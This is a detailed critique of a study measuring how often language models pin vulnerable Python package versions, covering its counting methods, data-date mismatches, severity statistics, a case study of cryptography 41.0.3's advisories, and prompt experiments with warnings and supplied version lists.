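The range of 9 to 31 months mostly reflects differences in the models' cutoffs. Kimi's median version dates from July 2023 and Qwen3.5's from June 2023, so by February 2026 they were 31 and 32 months old. But Kimi's cutoff is April 2024, 9 months after its median version, while Qwen3.5's is January 2026, 31 months after. The researchers got both cutoffs, and four of the others, by asking the models, which can be wrong about their own training.

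Six models with cutoffs between April 2024 and January 2025 produced NumPy 2.2.5, which came out in April 2025. Wang and colleagues think the models guessed a plausible next number. The models' training data may also run later than the stated cutoffs, which would explain why they all produced the same real release. If so, the versions they chose lag even further behind the latest releases in their training data than the stated cutoffs suggest.

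### Could the models have known?

For each model, Wang and colleagues listed the distinct CVEs that affected the versions it chose and checked when each became public. The share that was public before the model's cutoff ranged from 72% for Gemini to 91% for Qwen3.5. They conclude that the exposure was avoidable in principle. When they reported their findings, OpenAI's support team replied that there was no built-in CVE check when its models suggest versions.

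The percentages count each CVE once, however many answers it affects, so they can't show what share of the vulnerable choices was avoidable. For example, one answer might pin an obsolete release with nine CVEs, all published before the cutoff, while nine other answers pin the same version, whose only CVE was published after the cutoff. In that case, 90% of the distinct CVEs would have been public before the cutoff, but the model could have avoided only one of its ten vulnerable choices.

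Flask 2.3.3, one of the five most common vulnerable versions in PinTrace, is a real case of the second kind. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Flask package* lists three advisories since 2020, one each from 2023, 2025 and 2026. According to OSV's *CVE-2023-30861*, Flask's maintainers fixed the 2023 flaw in 2.3.2. The 2025 advisory concerns 3.1.0. Version 2.3.3 therefore seems to have had no known vulnerability until February 2026, after every model's cutoff.

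### Versions that were never released

Wang and colleagues could not look up 2,998 of the versions in the inline answers because those versions match no release on PyPI. They report this as 11.23% of library uses.

In 92% of these cases, the model produced a plausible version number that the maintainers never released. For example, several models gave opencv-python 4.8.0, leaving off the last part of the number. OpenCV's Python releases have four-part numbers, such as 4.8.0.74 and 4.8.0.76, so installing exactly 4.8.0 would fail.

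In the other 241 cases, the package name had no match, as when a model wrote `bio` for biopython. Some of these mismatches come from gaps in the researchers' translation table rather than errors by the models. One of their examples, `scikit_learn`, should have matched because PyPI treats underscores and hyphens in names as the same character.

The 11.23% invalid rate is low because its denominator includes the library uses with no stated version, about a quarter of inline uses. The validity rates for the ten models imply that roughly 13.9% of the versions they stated were invalid. Qwen3 30B has the lowest invalid rate per library use (7.3%) because it seldom stated a version, but the highest per stated version (20.6%). GPT-5.4 has the lowest rate per stated version, at 8.7%.

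Further uses dropped out for other reasons. GPT-5.4's explicit answers contain 2,728 library uses. The 427 vulnerable uses were 21.96% of those that resolved, so only about 1,944 resolved. Only about two of the 176 versions it stated were invalid, so most of the missing 784 uses probably involved names that the lookup could not match, such as modules from the user's own project.

### Vulnerable versions that the models did not choose

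GPT-5.4 gave no version for 94% of its library uses in requirements files, but 28.1% of its tasks count as exposed. Most of that exposure must come from the latest releases, which the researchers filled in where the model gave no version.

In the published figures, GPT-5.4 stated a version for only 176 uses. Even if all of those were vulnerable, at least 251 (59%) of its 427 vulnerable uses must have come from the latest-release rule. The same subtraction gives a minimum for three more models.

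| Model (explicit prompt) | Versions stated | Vulnerable uses | Fewest the model cannot have chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 176 | 427 | 251 | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 228 | 495 | 267 | 54% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 224 | 350 | 126 | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 462 | 536 | 74 | 14% |

The true numbers are almost certainly higher. If the versions GPT-5.4 stated were vulnerable about as often as those in its inline answers (roughly 41%), they would account for about 70 vulnerable uses, and the rule would account for the other 360 or so.

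The same reasoning shows that five models stated most of their vulnerable versions themselves under the inline prompt. GPT-5.4 omitted the version for 115 inline uses. Even if the latest release was vulnerable in all 115 cases, the model stated at least 712 of its 827 vulnerable versions, or 86%. The minimum is 82% for Qwen3.5, 78% for MiniMax, 77% for Gemini and 65% for Claude.

It's much less clear for the others. Kimi K2.5, which has the highest exposure at 55.7%, must have chosen at least 29% of its vulnerable versions. Qwen3 30B, which has the lowest at 36.7%, left out the version almost three times in four, so the calculation gives no minimum for it. The highest and lowest exposures therefore both come from models whose results depend heavily on the latest-release rule. The five models that stated most of their versions have exposures between 46.2% and 52.1%, which is a better estimate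 of how often models recommend a vulnerable version for tasks like these.

### Django 6.0.1, counted 400 times

The release dates of Django and Flask explain much of why the latest release of a package is so often vulnerable.

The vulnerable version that PinTrace counted most often is Django 6.0.1, which appears 400 times across all ten models. It came out on 6 January 2026 (Django, 2026), and nine of the models have cutoffs of August 2025 or earlier. Wang and colleagues report that one of the nine, GPT-5.4, never specified a version newer than its cutoff, but Django 6.0.1 still appears in its results. The latest-release rule must have supplied it for GPT-5.4, and almost certainly supplied it in nearly all of the 400 cases.

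Django 6.0.1 was the latest release for only four weeks. On 3 February the Django team released 6.0.2 to fix six vulnerabilities. One of them lets an attacker inject database commands through certain searches of map data. OSV's *GHSA-mwm9-4648-f68q* (2026), published the same day, lists 6.0.1 among the affected versions. The rule could assign 6.0.1 only if the list of PyPI releases predated 6.0.2, and the lookup could flag it only if the advisory data was from 3 February or later.

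Flask suggests that the release data and the advisory data were at least two weeks apart. Flask 3.1.2 is also among the five most common vulnerable versions, and only the 2026 advisory can account for it. Pallets' *Changes*, the release history kept by Flask's maintainers, dates the fixed version, 3.1.3, to 18 February. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2151* (2026) followed on 21 February. The researchers date both sets of data to February 2026, but they seem to have combined releases from the start of February, or earlier, with advisories from the second half of the month. Someone who installed Django and Flask without specifying versions at the time of those advisories would have received 6.0.2 and 3.1.3, which contain the fixes.

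This mismatch matters a great deal for the explicit prompt, where GPT-5.4 rarely stated versions. Most of its Django and Flask tasks would therefore have been assigned Django 6.0.1 or Flask 3.1.2. Those two packages appear in up to 149 tasks, and GPT-5.4 had 281 exposed tasks in all, so around half of its exposure could come from two packages whose fixes were already out.

The inline results hold up better. The ten models had 4,997 exposed tasks between them, or 50% on average, and Django 6.0.1 can account for at most 400 of those. Flask accounts for about 600 more, because the 2026 flaw affects every version before 3.1.3, so a model could not have named a safe version. Without either package, average exposure would still be around 40%.

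The mismatch also affects Wang and colleagues' conclusion that a small update rarely helps. They base it on their finding that for 95% of the 1,289 distinct vulnerable versions, every release with the same major version (the first part of the number) has at least one CVE. With a release list that ends at 3.1.2, Flask has no safe release, and Django 6 has none either. Two weeks later, both had fixes within the same major version. The 2024 requests flaw was fixed the same way, in 2.32.0, and NewReleases' *pypi requests 2.32.4* (2025) records a fix for another flaw in June 2025. For these three packages, at least, a small update removes the flaws described here.

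PinTrace may also have missed some vulnerable versions. The models stated 4.2.0 for Django 43% of the time, but OSV lists that release as 4.2. Although Python's installers treat the two as equal, a lookup that compares the text exactly would find no advisories for 4.2.0 and count it as safe. This could be why Django 4.2.0 is not among the five most common vulnerable versions, while djangorestframework 3.14.0 is, even though that package appears in less than a third as many tasks as Django.

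Unsupported versions can also go unflagged. Django's maintainers no longer support series such as 5.0, so they did not check them for the February flaws, and OSV does not list those versions as affected by the map-search flaw. A model that pins an unsupported release can therefore look better on that advisory than one that pins a supported release from January.

### Severity per version and severity per record

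Under the inline prompt, 63% to 75% of the vulnerable versions were rated High or Critical, depending on the model. Only 28.9% of OSV's Python records have such a rating, and Wang and colleagues infer from the difference that models prefer versions with especially severe flaws.

One of these percentages is a share of versions and the other is a share of records, and a version can have many records. If a version takes the rating of its worst flaw, a single High record makes it High. For example, of the six flaws in Django 6.0.1 that were fixed in February, the Django team rated three high, two moderate and one low. Half of these flaws are high, but the version would count once, as High.

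Suppose vulnerable versions drew their flaws at random from OSV's records. A version with $n$ flaws would then have at least one rated High or Critical with probability

$$1-(1-0.289)^n$$

The probability is 29% with one flaw, 64% with three and 74% with four. Versions with three or four ordinary flaws each would therefore produce almost exactly the range the researchers found, without any preference for severe flaws. That many is plausible for old versions, and the researchers' example, cryptography 41.0.3, has seven. A fair comparison would apply the same rule to the versions that models chose and to other versions of the same packages.

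Ratings also differ between records of the same flaw. The flaw in Django's map searches scores 8.1 (High) in GitHub's database but 5.4 (Medium) in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-44* (2026), which uses an older version of the scoring system. The Flask flaw scores 4.3 (Medium) in the Python advisory database and 2.3 (Low) in OSV's *CVE-2026-27205* (2026). When a study merges records of one CVE, its severity figures depend on which score it keeps.

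DeepSeek's result for the explicit prompt looks wrong. Only 12% of its vulnerable versions are High or Critical, compared with 65% to 79% for the other nine models and 71% for DeepSeek with the inline prompt. A change of prompt seems unlikely to make that much difference, so an error in the data is more likely.

### Why there are two totals

The ten models' vulnerable uses under the inline prompt add up to 9,156. Wang and colleagues give a total of 6,378 for the same prompt when they discuss how much the models agree, and they do not explain the difference.

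The larger figure probably counts every import line, while the smaller one counts each version once per task. A Django program often imports from several parts of the package, such as `django.db`, `django.urls` and `django.http`. Three such lines would add three to the larger figure and one to the smaller. The difference can't come from leaving out the versions that the latest-release rule supplied, because the 6,378 include the 400 appearances of Django 6.0.1.

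Other figures in the study support this. Kimi K2.5 had 557 exposed tasks and 1,396 vulnerable uses, an average of 2.5 per exposed task. The researchers also report that just under 30% of those tasks contained two or more vulnerable versions. If the other 70% had one each, the rest would need about six each, which is implausible for answers to short programming questions. Counting repeated imports would explain the high average. The smaller total averages 1.3 vulnerable versions per exposed task across all ten models, which fits a minority of tasks having two or three.

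If this is right, the library vulnerability rates in the table give extra weight to packages that programs import on several lines, such as Django. This would not affect task exposure.

### No human baseline

PinTrace does not compare the models' choices with versions chosen by people. The accepted Stack Overflow answers to the same questions would be a poor comparison, because programmers seldom put version comments on their imports. Most of those answers would fall under the latest-release rule, so we would learn little about which versions the programmers would have installed.

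Requirements files that people wrote for similar programs would make a better baseline. If those files also pin requests 2.31.0 most of the time, the models are repeating a common habit, and a developer who accepts their suggestion is no worse off than before. If most developers have moved on to 2.32.4 or later, the models are bringing back a flaw that people had mostly fixed. Wang and colleagues say developers traditionally chose versions deliberately, after reading changelogs and security advisories, but the continuing downloads of vulnerable Log4j versions suggest that many are less careful.

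## What one flagged version puts at risk: cryptography 41.0.3

Wang and colleagues begin with an example of the problem they measure. A task from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python programming problems, calls for the encryption package cryptography. A model writes plausible code and adds a comment giving the package's version as 41.0.3. That version exists and installs without an error, but the researchers report that it has seven known CVEs.

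PinTrace counts one vulnerable use in this program and classes its task as exposed, like 36.7% to 55.7% of the tasks in the main results. The count does not depend on what the program does with the package, so a script that encrypts one string counts the same as a server that reads certificates from untrusted sources.

The package's maintainers, the Python Cryptographic Authority (PyCA), released version 41.0.3 on 1 August 2023 as a security fix. According to OSV's *GHSA-jm77-qphf-c4w8* (2023), published the same day, versions up to 41.0.2 included a vulnerable copy of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library written in C. The first advisory against 41.0.3 followed on 21 September, so it was a sensible version to recommend for seven weeks, as requests 2.31.0 was for a year.

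### The seven flaws of February 2026

By late February 2026, OSV had seven advisories for 41.0.3, which matches the researchers' figure. Five have their own CVE identifiers. The other two cover flaws in the package's copy of OpenSSL, and the CVEs for those flaws are assigned to OpenSSL. One of the seven appeared on 10 February, so the advisory data behind the example must be at least that recent.

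Three of the flaws can crash a program that handles certificate files:

- PKCS7 is a format for bundles of certificates. OSV's *GHSA-jfhm-5ghh-2f97* (2023) describes a crash when a program passes a malformed bundle to `load_pem_pkcs7_certificates` or `load_der_pkcs7_certificates`. The published example that triggers it is only 13 bytes long.
- PKCS12 files can hold private keys as well as certificates. OSV's *CVE-2024-0727* (2024) concerns a malicious file that crashes OpenSSL, so the attacker needs a program that opens files from outside. GitLab names the OpenSSL functions involved, including `PKCS12_parse()`.
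- A program can also crash while writing a PKCS12 file. According to OSV's *CVE-2024-26130* (2024), this happens in `pkcs12.serialize_key_and_certificates` if the certificate doesn't match the private key and the program has also set an option called `hmac_hash`. An attacker might supply the mismatched pair, but the option is normally in the programmer's hands.

Two others can expose secrets. OSV's *GHSA-3ww4-gg4f-jr7f* (2024) describes a timing attack on RSA, an older method of exchanging keys. An attacker who has captured encrypted messages sends altered versions to the server and uses small differences in its response times to work out the contents. The advisory applies to servers that use RSA key exchange for TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. MITRE's *CVE-2023-50782* (2024) attributes the flaw to an incomplete fix for a vulnerability from 2020.

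The other flaw that can expose secrets involves elliptic curves, the mathematical structures behind many modern keys. A program that loads a public key should check that the key is a valid point on its curve and that it belongs to the right group of points, but version 41.0.3 skips the second check. OSV's *GHSA-r6ph-v2qm-q3c2* (2026) explains that an attacker can supply a weak key, and the shared secret computed from it leaks the last bits of the victim's private key. The attack works only on programs that load outside keys with a function such as `load_pem_public_key` and use a curve from the SECT family. PyCA notes that real applications rarely use these curves.

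The remaining two OSV advisories concern the copy of OpenSSL included in cryptography. *GHSA-v8gr-m533-ghj9* (2023) covers versions 2.5 to 41.0.3, and *GHSA-h4gh-qq45-vh27* (2024) covers versions 37.0.0 to 43.0.0. Neither names a function, and both refer readers to OpenSSL's own notices. The 2023 notice concerns POLY1305, a method of detecting altered messages, on some Windows machines. The 2024 notice concerns a crash while checking the name in a certificate.

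Both apply only to wheels, the ready-built files that most users download from PyPI. Someone who builds the package from source uses their own copy of OpenSSL and has to keep it up to date. A scanner that reads only `cryptography==41.0.3` can't distinguish between the two kinds of installation.

### Nine advisories by June

OSV has since added at least two more advisories. OSV's *GHSA-m959-cc7f-wv43* (March 2026) concerns certificates that forbid particular domain names, which cryptography did not fully enforce when it validated a server's certificate. The affected range starts at the package's first release, so it includes 41.0.3. But PyCA's *X.509 Verification*, part of the package's documentation, dates the validation classes to version 42.0.0, and PyCA's announcement of that release lists validation as a new feature. Version 41.0.3 therefore seems to lack the vulnerable code, and the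 match is probably a false positive.

The other, OSV's *GHSA-537c-gmf6-5ccf* (2026), appeared on 15 June. It reports another flaw in the bundled OpenSSL that affects every cryptography version from 0.5 to 48.0.0.

Counting records instead of flaws gives a larger total of at least eleven. The RSA flaw has a second record, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1283* (2026), published in July 2026, and the PKCS7 flaw has a second from 2023. Wang and colleagues' merging step would remove these duplicates.

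The table shows which flaws could matter to two kinds of program. The severities come from OSV, with two exceptions. The score for the flaw in writing PKCS12 files comes from *CVE-2024-26130* (2024) by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, and the rating for the 2024 OpenSSL flaw comes from Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-h4gh-qq45-vh27*.

| Flaw | Published | Severity | First fixed release | Program that encrypts a string | Server that parses certificates |
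|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundled OpenSSL, 2023 | September 2023 | Low | 41.0.4 | No | No |
| Loading PKCS7 bundles | November 2023 | 5.9 Medium | 41.0.6 | No | If it accepts PKCS7 |
| Opening PKCS12 files | January 2024 | 5.5 Medium | 42.0.2 | No | If it accepts PKCS12 |
| RSA timing | February 2024 | 7.5 High | 42.0.0 | No | If it also decrypts RSA messages |
| Writing PKCS12 files | February 2024 | 7.5 High | 42.0.4 | No | If it also exports PKCS12 with the option set |
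| Bundled OpenSSL, 2024 | September 2024 | Medium | 43.0.1 | No | If it checks names through OpenSSL |
| Weak keys on SECT curves | February 2026 | 8.2 High | 46.0.5 | No | If it uses outsiders' keys on these curves |
| Forbidden domain names | March 2026 | 5.3 Medium or 1.7 Low | 46.0.6 | No | No, the feature is absent |
| Bundled OpenSSL, 2026 | June 2026 | 7.5 High | 48.0.1 | Unclear | Unclear |

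### The string and the server

The package's download page on PyPI, *pyca/cryptography*, includes a typical short program that generates a key, encrypts a message with a ready-made recipe called Fernet, and decrypts it. Fernet encrypts the message with AES and separately checks that nobody has altered it. The program opens no certificate files and uses neither RSA nor elliptic curves, so eight of the nine flaws don't affect it.

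The June 2026 OpenSSL flaw is harder to dismiss because the advisory doesn't name the faulty function, and Fernet runs on the bundled OpenSSL. But the flaw's severity score lists a loss of availability and none of confidentiality or integrity, so the expected harm is a crash rather than a leaked message. An attacker would also need to control something the program processes. If the program only encrypts text that its own user typed, it's hard to see how an outsider could do that.

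A server could be at much greater risk. Suppose a web service lets customers upload certificates and sends reminders before they expire. If it accepts PKCS7 bundles, any customer can send the 13 bytes from the advisory and crash the process that reads them. If it also accepts PKCS12 files, there is a second way to crash it. A service that only reads ordinary certificates, one per file, calls neither of the faulty PKCS7 functions and may be nearly as safe as the program that encrypts a string.

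The PKCS7 crash scores only 5.9, but it is more urgent for this service than the flaw with the highest severity score because a single upload can trigger it. The highest-scoring flaw, at 8.2, involves weak keys on SECT curves. Few customers will have such keys, and the attack only matters if the service uses them in a key exchange or to check signatures.

### How many findings are left after checking for use

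Reviewing advisories by hand like this is slow, so researchers have tried to automate parts of it. The simplest check is whether the package is present when the program runs, because a package that developers use only for testing or building may never reach the production machine.

Pashchenko, Plate and colleagues (2018), in *Vulnerable Open Source Dependencies*, applied this check to 10,905 versions of the 200 open-source Java libraries that the software company SAP used most. About 20% of the dependencies with a known vulnerability were not deployed with the library, so the researchers did not count them as a danger. They found that updating to a newer version could fix 81% of the vulnerable dependencies. *On the Impact of Security Vulnerabilities in the npm and RubyGems Dependency Networks* (2021) followed their advice and counted only the dependencies that packages need at run time.

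Removing a fifth of the findings helps but leaves most of them. The same step would probably remove fewer from PinTrace, because its findings come from imports in the program itself rather than from a separate list of testing tools. It could matter more in npm projects, since *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) links some packages in generated web applications to tools for compiling native code.

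A stricter check is whether the program can reach the vulnerable function. A tool builds a call graph, a map of which functions call which others, by starting from the program's own code and following each call into the packages. If no path leads to the vulnerable function, the tool treats the finding as unreachable.

Mir, Keshani and Proksch examined three million recent Java packages in *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation in the Maven Ecosystem* (2023). When they counted every transitive dependency, about a third of the packages had a vulnerable one, but fewer than 1% had a call path to the vulnerable code.

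We can't apply that reduction to PinTrace and conclude that only one or two tasks in a hundred are at risk, because most dependencies in the Maven study are several steps removed from the package that brings them in, and the path can end at any step. PinTrace counts packages that the program imports directly and presumably uses. The string example shows that a direct import can still be harmless, but we would need call graphs for the PinTrace answers to know how common that is.

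### What a call graph misses

If a tool finds no path from a Python program to the faulty code, the program may still run it. A Python program can choose a function by name while it is running, for example from a configuration file, and a tool that only reads the source may not be able to tell which function that will be. Many of the Python functions in cryptography also pass their work to compiled Rust and C code. The faulty OpenSSL code is in that compiled part, so a tool that follows only Python calls can't trace a path to it.

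The tool also needs the name of the function to look for. Of the nine advisories for 41.0.3, only three name a function in the Python package. For the rest, somebody has to read the patch or OpenSSL's notice and work out which Python calls lead to the flaw. If that person misses a call, the tool will wrongly dismiss findings.

The risk also depends on the other packages in a Python environment, because they normally all share a single copy of cryptography. The user's own script may only encrypt strings while another package loads certificates from the network.

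A correct reachability result can become wrong when the code changes. A developer who starts with the string example might add a page for uploading certificates six months later without changing the pinned version, and PKCS7 bundles would then reach the faulty function. Teams that use reachability to put off an update therefore have to repeat the analysis whenever the code changes, which for a short program is usually more work than updating the package.

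I expect dynamic calls to be a minor problem for most PinTrace answers, which are short enough to read in full. Dynamic calls matter much more in a large web application, where nobody wants to check every advisory by hand.

### Whether attackers use these flaws

Most published vulnerabilities have never been exploited, as far as anyone knows. Two public sources help find the exceptions. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of vulnerabilities for which it has evidence of attacks.

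The scores for cryptography's flaws are low. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0727* (2024) gives the highest, 3.2%, to the flaw in opening malicious PKCS12 files, and does not show it on CISA's list. vuln.today's *CVE-2023-50782* (2026) gives the RSA timing flaw 1.1%, and Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-26130* gives the flaw in writing PKCS12 files 0.83%. The PKCS7 crash scores 0.59% in Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2023-49083*, but still ranks above 68% of all scored vulnerabilities. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-34073* (2026), the domain-name flaw scores below 1% and is not on CISA's list either.

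CISA also assesses new vulnerabilities individually. In its assessment of the SECT flaw, included in MITRE's *CVE-2026-26007* (2026), CISA reported no known exploitation and no easy way to automate an attack. But it did so one day after the advisory came out, when attackers had had little time to try.

An EPSS score estimates how likely a flaw is to be exploited anywhere on the internet, so it is a poor guide to the risk for a particular program. The flaw in opening PKCS12 files is in OpenSSL, which many other products also include, so an attack that exploits it may well not involve cryptography 41.0.3. On the other hand, a certificate service that uses this version to load PKCS7 bundles from anyone is easy to crash, even if the PKCS7 flaw has a low score.

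Both sources also identify vulnerabilities by CVE. Fluid Attacks shows no EPSS score for the 2024 OpenSSL advisory or the other two OpenSSL advisories, because none of them has its own CVE. A team that ignores every finding without a high EPSS score would drop all three without anyone having assessed them, unless its scanner links them to OpenSSL's own CVEs.

### Updating to a safe version

All nine flaws have a fix, but no 41.x release contains all the fixes. Version 41.0.4 fixes the first OpenSSL flaw, 41.0.6 fixes the PKCS7 crash, and 42.0.0 fixes the RSA flaw. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that small updates rarely help is therefore right for cryptography 41, although it was wrong for Flask, Django and requests.

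A medium-sized update from 41.0.3 can bring new flaws. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Cryptography package* lists an OpenSSL flaw that affects versions 42.0.0 to 44.0.0 but not 41.0.3. Vulners' *CVE-2026-39892 cryptography has a buffer overflow* describes another flaw that appeared in 45.0.0 and lasted until 46.0.7.

Version 48.0.1 is the first to fix all nine, but it too has a newer vulnerability. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-69247* (2026), versions from 44.0.0 onwards leak information when they fail to decrypt certain PKCS7 messages, and an attacker who can send many such messages may recover the key that protects the content. Version 50.0.0 fixed this in August 2026. If a model replaced 41.0.3 with 48.0.1, it would remove nine advisories, but PinTrace would still count one vulnerable use.

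The latest release on PyPI is 50.0.2, from 30 September 2026. Updating the string program to it should be easy because the program uses so little of the package. A certificate server would benefit most from the update but is also more likely to break, so it needs more testing. For example, PyCA warned in the 42.0.0 announcement that the next major version would stop accepting certificates with negative serial numbers.

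### How much the databases disagree

Sources differ on the severity of the PKCS7 crash. OSV scores it 5.9, or Medium, and Red Hat's *CVE-2023-49083* also rates it moderate, but Tenable's *CVE-2023-49083* rates it critical. The change history in NVD's *CVE-2023-49083* (2023) suggests why. GitHub originally submitted a rating for an easy attack that could alter data as well as crash the program, which gives a score of 9.1. The rating now in OSV is for a difficult attack that can only crash the program.

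The crash alone fits the description better, since a crash doesn't change any data. But a study would count this flaw as high-severity if it used Tenable's ratings, and not if it used OSV's.

Sources also disagree about the flaw in writing PKCS12 files. INCIBE scores it 7.5 (High), while Snyk, a company that sells vulnerability scanners, rates it medium. NVD's *CVE-2024-26130* lists the flaw as awaiting analysis. MITRE's record for the RSA flaw contains both a High score and Red Hat's own rating of "Moderate". The domain-name flaw scores 5.3 under version 3 of the scoring system and 1.7 under version 4.

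Databases also differ in which flaws they attribute to the package. Safety's *PyPi* (2023), an entry in a commercial vulnerability database, attributes another OpenSSL flaw, CVE-2023-5363, to cryptography and lists 41.0.5 as the fix. Snyk's *cryptography@41.0.0 vulnerabilities* lists a memory-exhaustion flaw in OpenSSL as a direct vulnerability of the package. Neither flaw is among the nine in the table. These differences are partly a matter of record-keeping, since OpenSSL publishes its own advisories and the maintainers of a Python database have to decide which ones to repeat.

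Such differences add up across a whole application. *A Comparative Study of Vulnerability Reporting by Software Composition Analysis Tools* (2021) ran nine scanners on OpenMRS, a large medical-records application written in Java and JavaScript. The number of vulnerable dependencies they reported ranged from 17 to 332 for the Java parts and from 32 to 239 for the JavaScript parts. The number of distinct vulnerabilities ranged from 36 to 313 for Java and from 45 to 234 for JavaScript. The researchers concluded that the accuracy of each tool's database was a major reason for the variation, and advised against relying on a single scanner.

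The choice of database should affect PinTrace's main rates less than these figures suggest. Every database mentioned here that covers 41.0.3 lists at least one advisory for it, so the version would count as vulnerable under any of them. The choice matters more for versions with a single advisory, especially a doubtful one such as the March 2026 match.

### More advisories in 2026

GitLab lists one new advisory for cryptography in 2025. In 2026 there were at least five by early August, three of which cover 41.0.3. Automated searching found at least one of these flaws. OSV credits the discovery of the SECT flaw, which had been in the package since its first release, to a team at the Chinese company Tencent and its "Atuin Automated Vulnerability Discovery Engine".

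The numbering in Python's advisory database is misleading, and makes the database seem to have grown much faster. The PKCS7 flaw became OSV's *PYSEC-2023-254* (2023) in late November 2023, which suggests roughly 250 Python advisories in the first eleven months of that year. The August 2026 flaw is OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3552*, a number 14 times as high.

Some of the new entries are for old flaws. On 7 July 2026 the database published OSV's *PYSEC-2026-800* (2026), about an OpenSSL flaw from early 2023. An hour and a half later it published the second record for the RSA flaw, number 1283. If the numbers in between belong to the same batch, the database added nearly 500 records in that time. A chart of new records would show a sharp rise in vulnerabilities in July, although researchers had known about some of them for years. The general rise in CVEs, which passed 100,000 by mid-November, is better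 evidence that disclosures are increasing.

Version 41.0.3 counts once whether it has seven advisories or nine, so the two new advisories don't change the vulnerability rate. The rate rises when an advisory covers versions that previously had none. In late February, cryptography 46.0.5 was the version that fixed the SECT flaw, and a model that suggested it would have been right. The June advisory covers every release from 0.5 to 48.0.0, so a study with a reference date after 15 June would count all of them as vulnerable, including 46.0.5. None of PinTrace's ten models could have suggested the fixed version, 48.0.1, because their training data ends months before its release.

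## PinTrace repeated with warnings and with safe versions supplied

When models had to state a version beside each import, about half of PinTrace's tasks ended up with a vulnerable one. Wang and colleagues then tested whether a better prompt would lower that figure. They gave the same 1,000 tasks to the same ten models under three further conditions, which makes four in all:

- the ordinary inline prompt from the main study
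- the same prompt with a warning to avoid versions with known CVEs, but no information about which versions those are
- the same prompt with a version list, which recommends one version of each library
- the version list plus API descriptions, meaning up to 20 function signatures per library (a signature is a function's name and the arguments it takes)

The researchers compiled the list from February 2026 data. For 91.33% of libraries, they took the most recent release without a CVE. They found no such release for the other 8.67%, so they took the release with the fewest CVEs.

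| Task exposure | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Version list | List and API descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% | 44.0% | 10.9% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5% | 54.8% | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7% | 51.9% | 15.8% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54.0% | 54.6% | 25.0% | 21.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.7% | 54.9% | 22.3% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 50.4% | 49.4% | 15.8% | 16.4% |
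| Qwen3 235B | 51.7% | 50.8% | 17.0% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 36.7% | 36.8% | 23.0% | 24.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 52.1% | 50.2% | 19.1% | 17.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.7% | 49.9% | 27.6% | 26.6% |

Average exposure was 50.0% with the ordinary prompt and 49.7% with the warning. The version list reduced it to about 19%. API descriptions made almost no further difference, which is unsurprising because they contain no vulnerability information.

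### The warning changed the versions but not the exposure

No model improved by more than 2.2 percentage points after the warning, which is within sampling error. Claude Sonnet 4.6's task exposure rose from 50.5% to 54.8%, and its library vulnerability rate rose from 38.58% to 46.55%, which is probably too large a rise to be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues don't explain Claude's result. Perhaps a warning about CVEs steers a model towards releases that were well known as security fixes, such as requests 2.31.0 or cryptography 41.0.3, which have since had advisories of their own. Checking this would require a list of the versions Claude chose with and without the warning.

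Several models seem to have chosen different versions after the warning. The researchers also ran the four prompts on 724 programming tasks from BigCodeBench and checked whether the stated versions installed and matched the code. Kimi K2.5's share of compatible programs rose from 33% to 60%, and Claude's from 16% to 38%. The most likely reason is that these models chose newer releases, which install more easily. If they did the same on the PinTrace tasks, the newer releases had known vulnerabilities about as often as the old ones.

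### Whether models can recall which versions are vulnerable

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models cannot connect a version number to its CVE records while writing code. They argue that a lack of information about the vulnerabilities does not fully explain this failure, because 72% to 91% of the CVEs were public before each model's cutoff.

That last step is weak. A model can train on data from after an advisory came out and still learn little from it, particularly if the advisory appears on a handful of pages and the vulnerable version appears in thousands of requirements files. The experiment can't distinguish a model that never learned about a flaw from one that learned about it but didn't use that knowledge. Asking each model whether requests 2.31.0 has a known vulnerability, and comparing the answer with the version it writes in code, would help to separate the two.

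Some outside evidence suggests that models remember CVE records poorly. Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, gave ChatGPT 100 real CVE numbers and asked it to describe each one. One evaluator judged 95 of the descriptions totally different from the originals. ChatGPT also failed to flag any of 100 made-up numbers as fake, and most of the descriptions it gave for them were plausible.

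However, ChatGPT did much better when it had to match real advisory texts to their CVE numbers, getting 94 of 100 right. That is hard to reconcile with its poor descriptions, unless the texts included the numbers. The example advisory that Abdullah and colleagues print has the CVE number as its first field, so the test would have been trivial if they left that field in. The study also tested an older model, and a model can choose a safe version without knowing any CVE numbers, as long as it knows, for example, that requests had a flaw before version 2.32.0.

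In a related experiment with 500 CVEs, *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)* (2025) asked models about one CVE while supplying text about another, and measured how much each answer drew on the supplied text. The models relied on the wrong text about as much as on the right text. This suggests they seldom recognise individual CVEs well enough to notice a mismatch.

Together, these results make it likely that models do not reliably recall which versions are vulnerable, whatever the exact reason. They also suggest that a model would follow an outdated version list as readily as a current one.

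### Why supplied versions did not remove all the exposure

With the version list, library vulnerability rates fell by 11 to 31 percentage points, to between 9.98% and 22.17%. Wang and colleagues give the reduction as 20 to 36 points in their discussion, which doesn't match their results. They attribute the remaining vulnerabilities to two causes.

The first is the 8.67% of libraries for which they found no CVE-free release. A model that follows the list for one of these libraries still gets a vulnerable version. The score treats a release with one CVE the same as a release with seven, so the model can avoid a finding only by using a different library.

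The other cause is that models import libraries that aren't on the list. Suppose the list recommends a version of Flask, and the model also imports an extension for user logins. The list doesn't give a version for the extension, so the model may use an old one.

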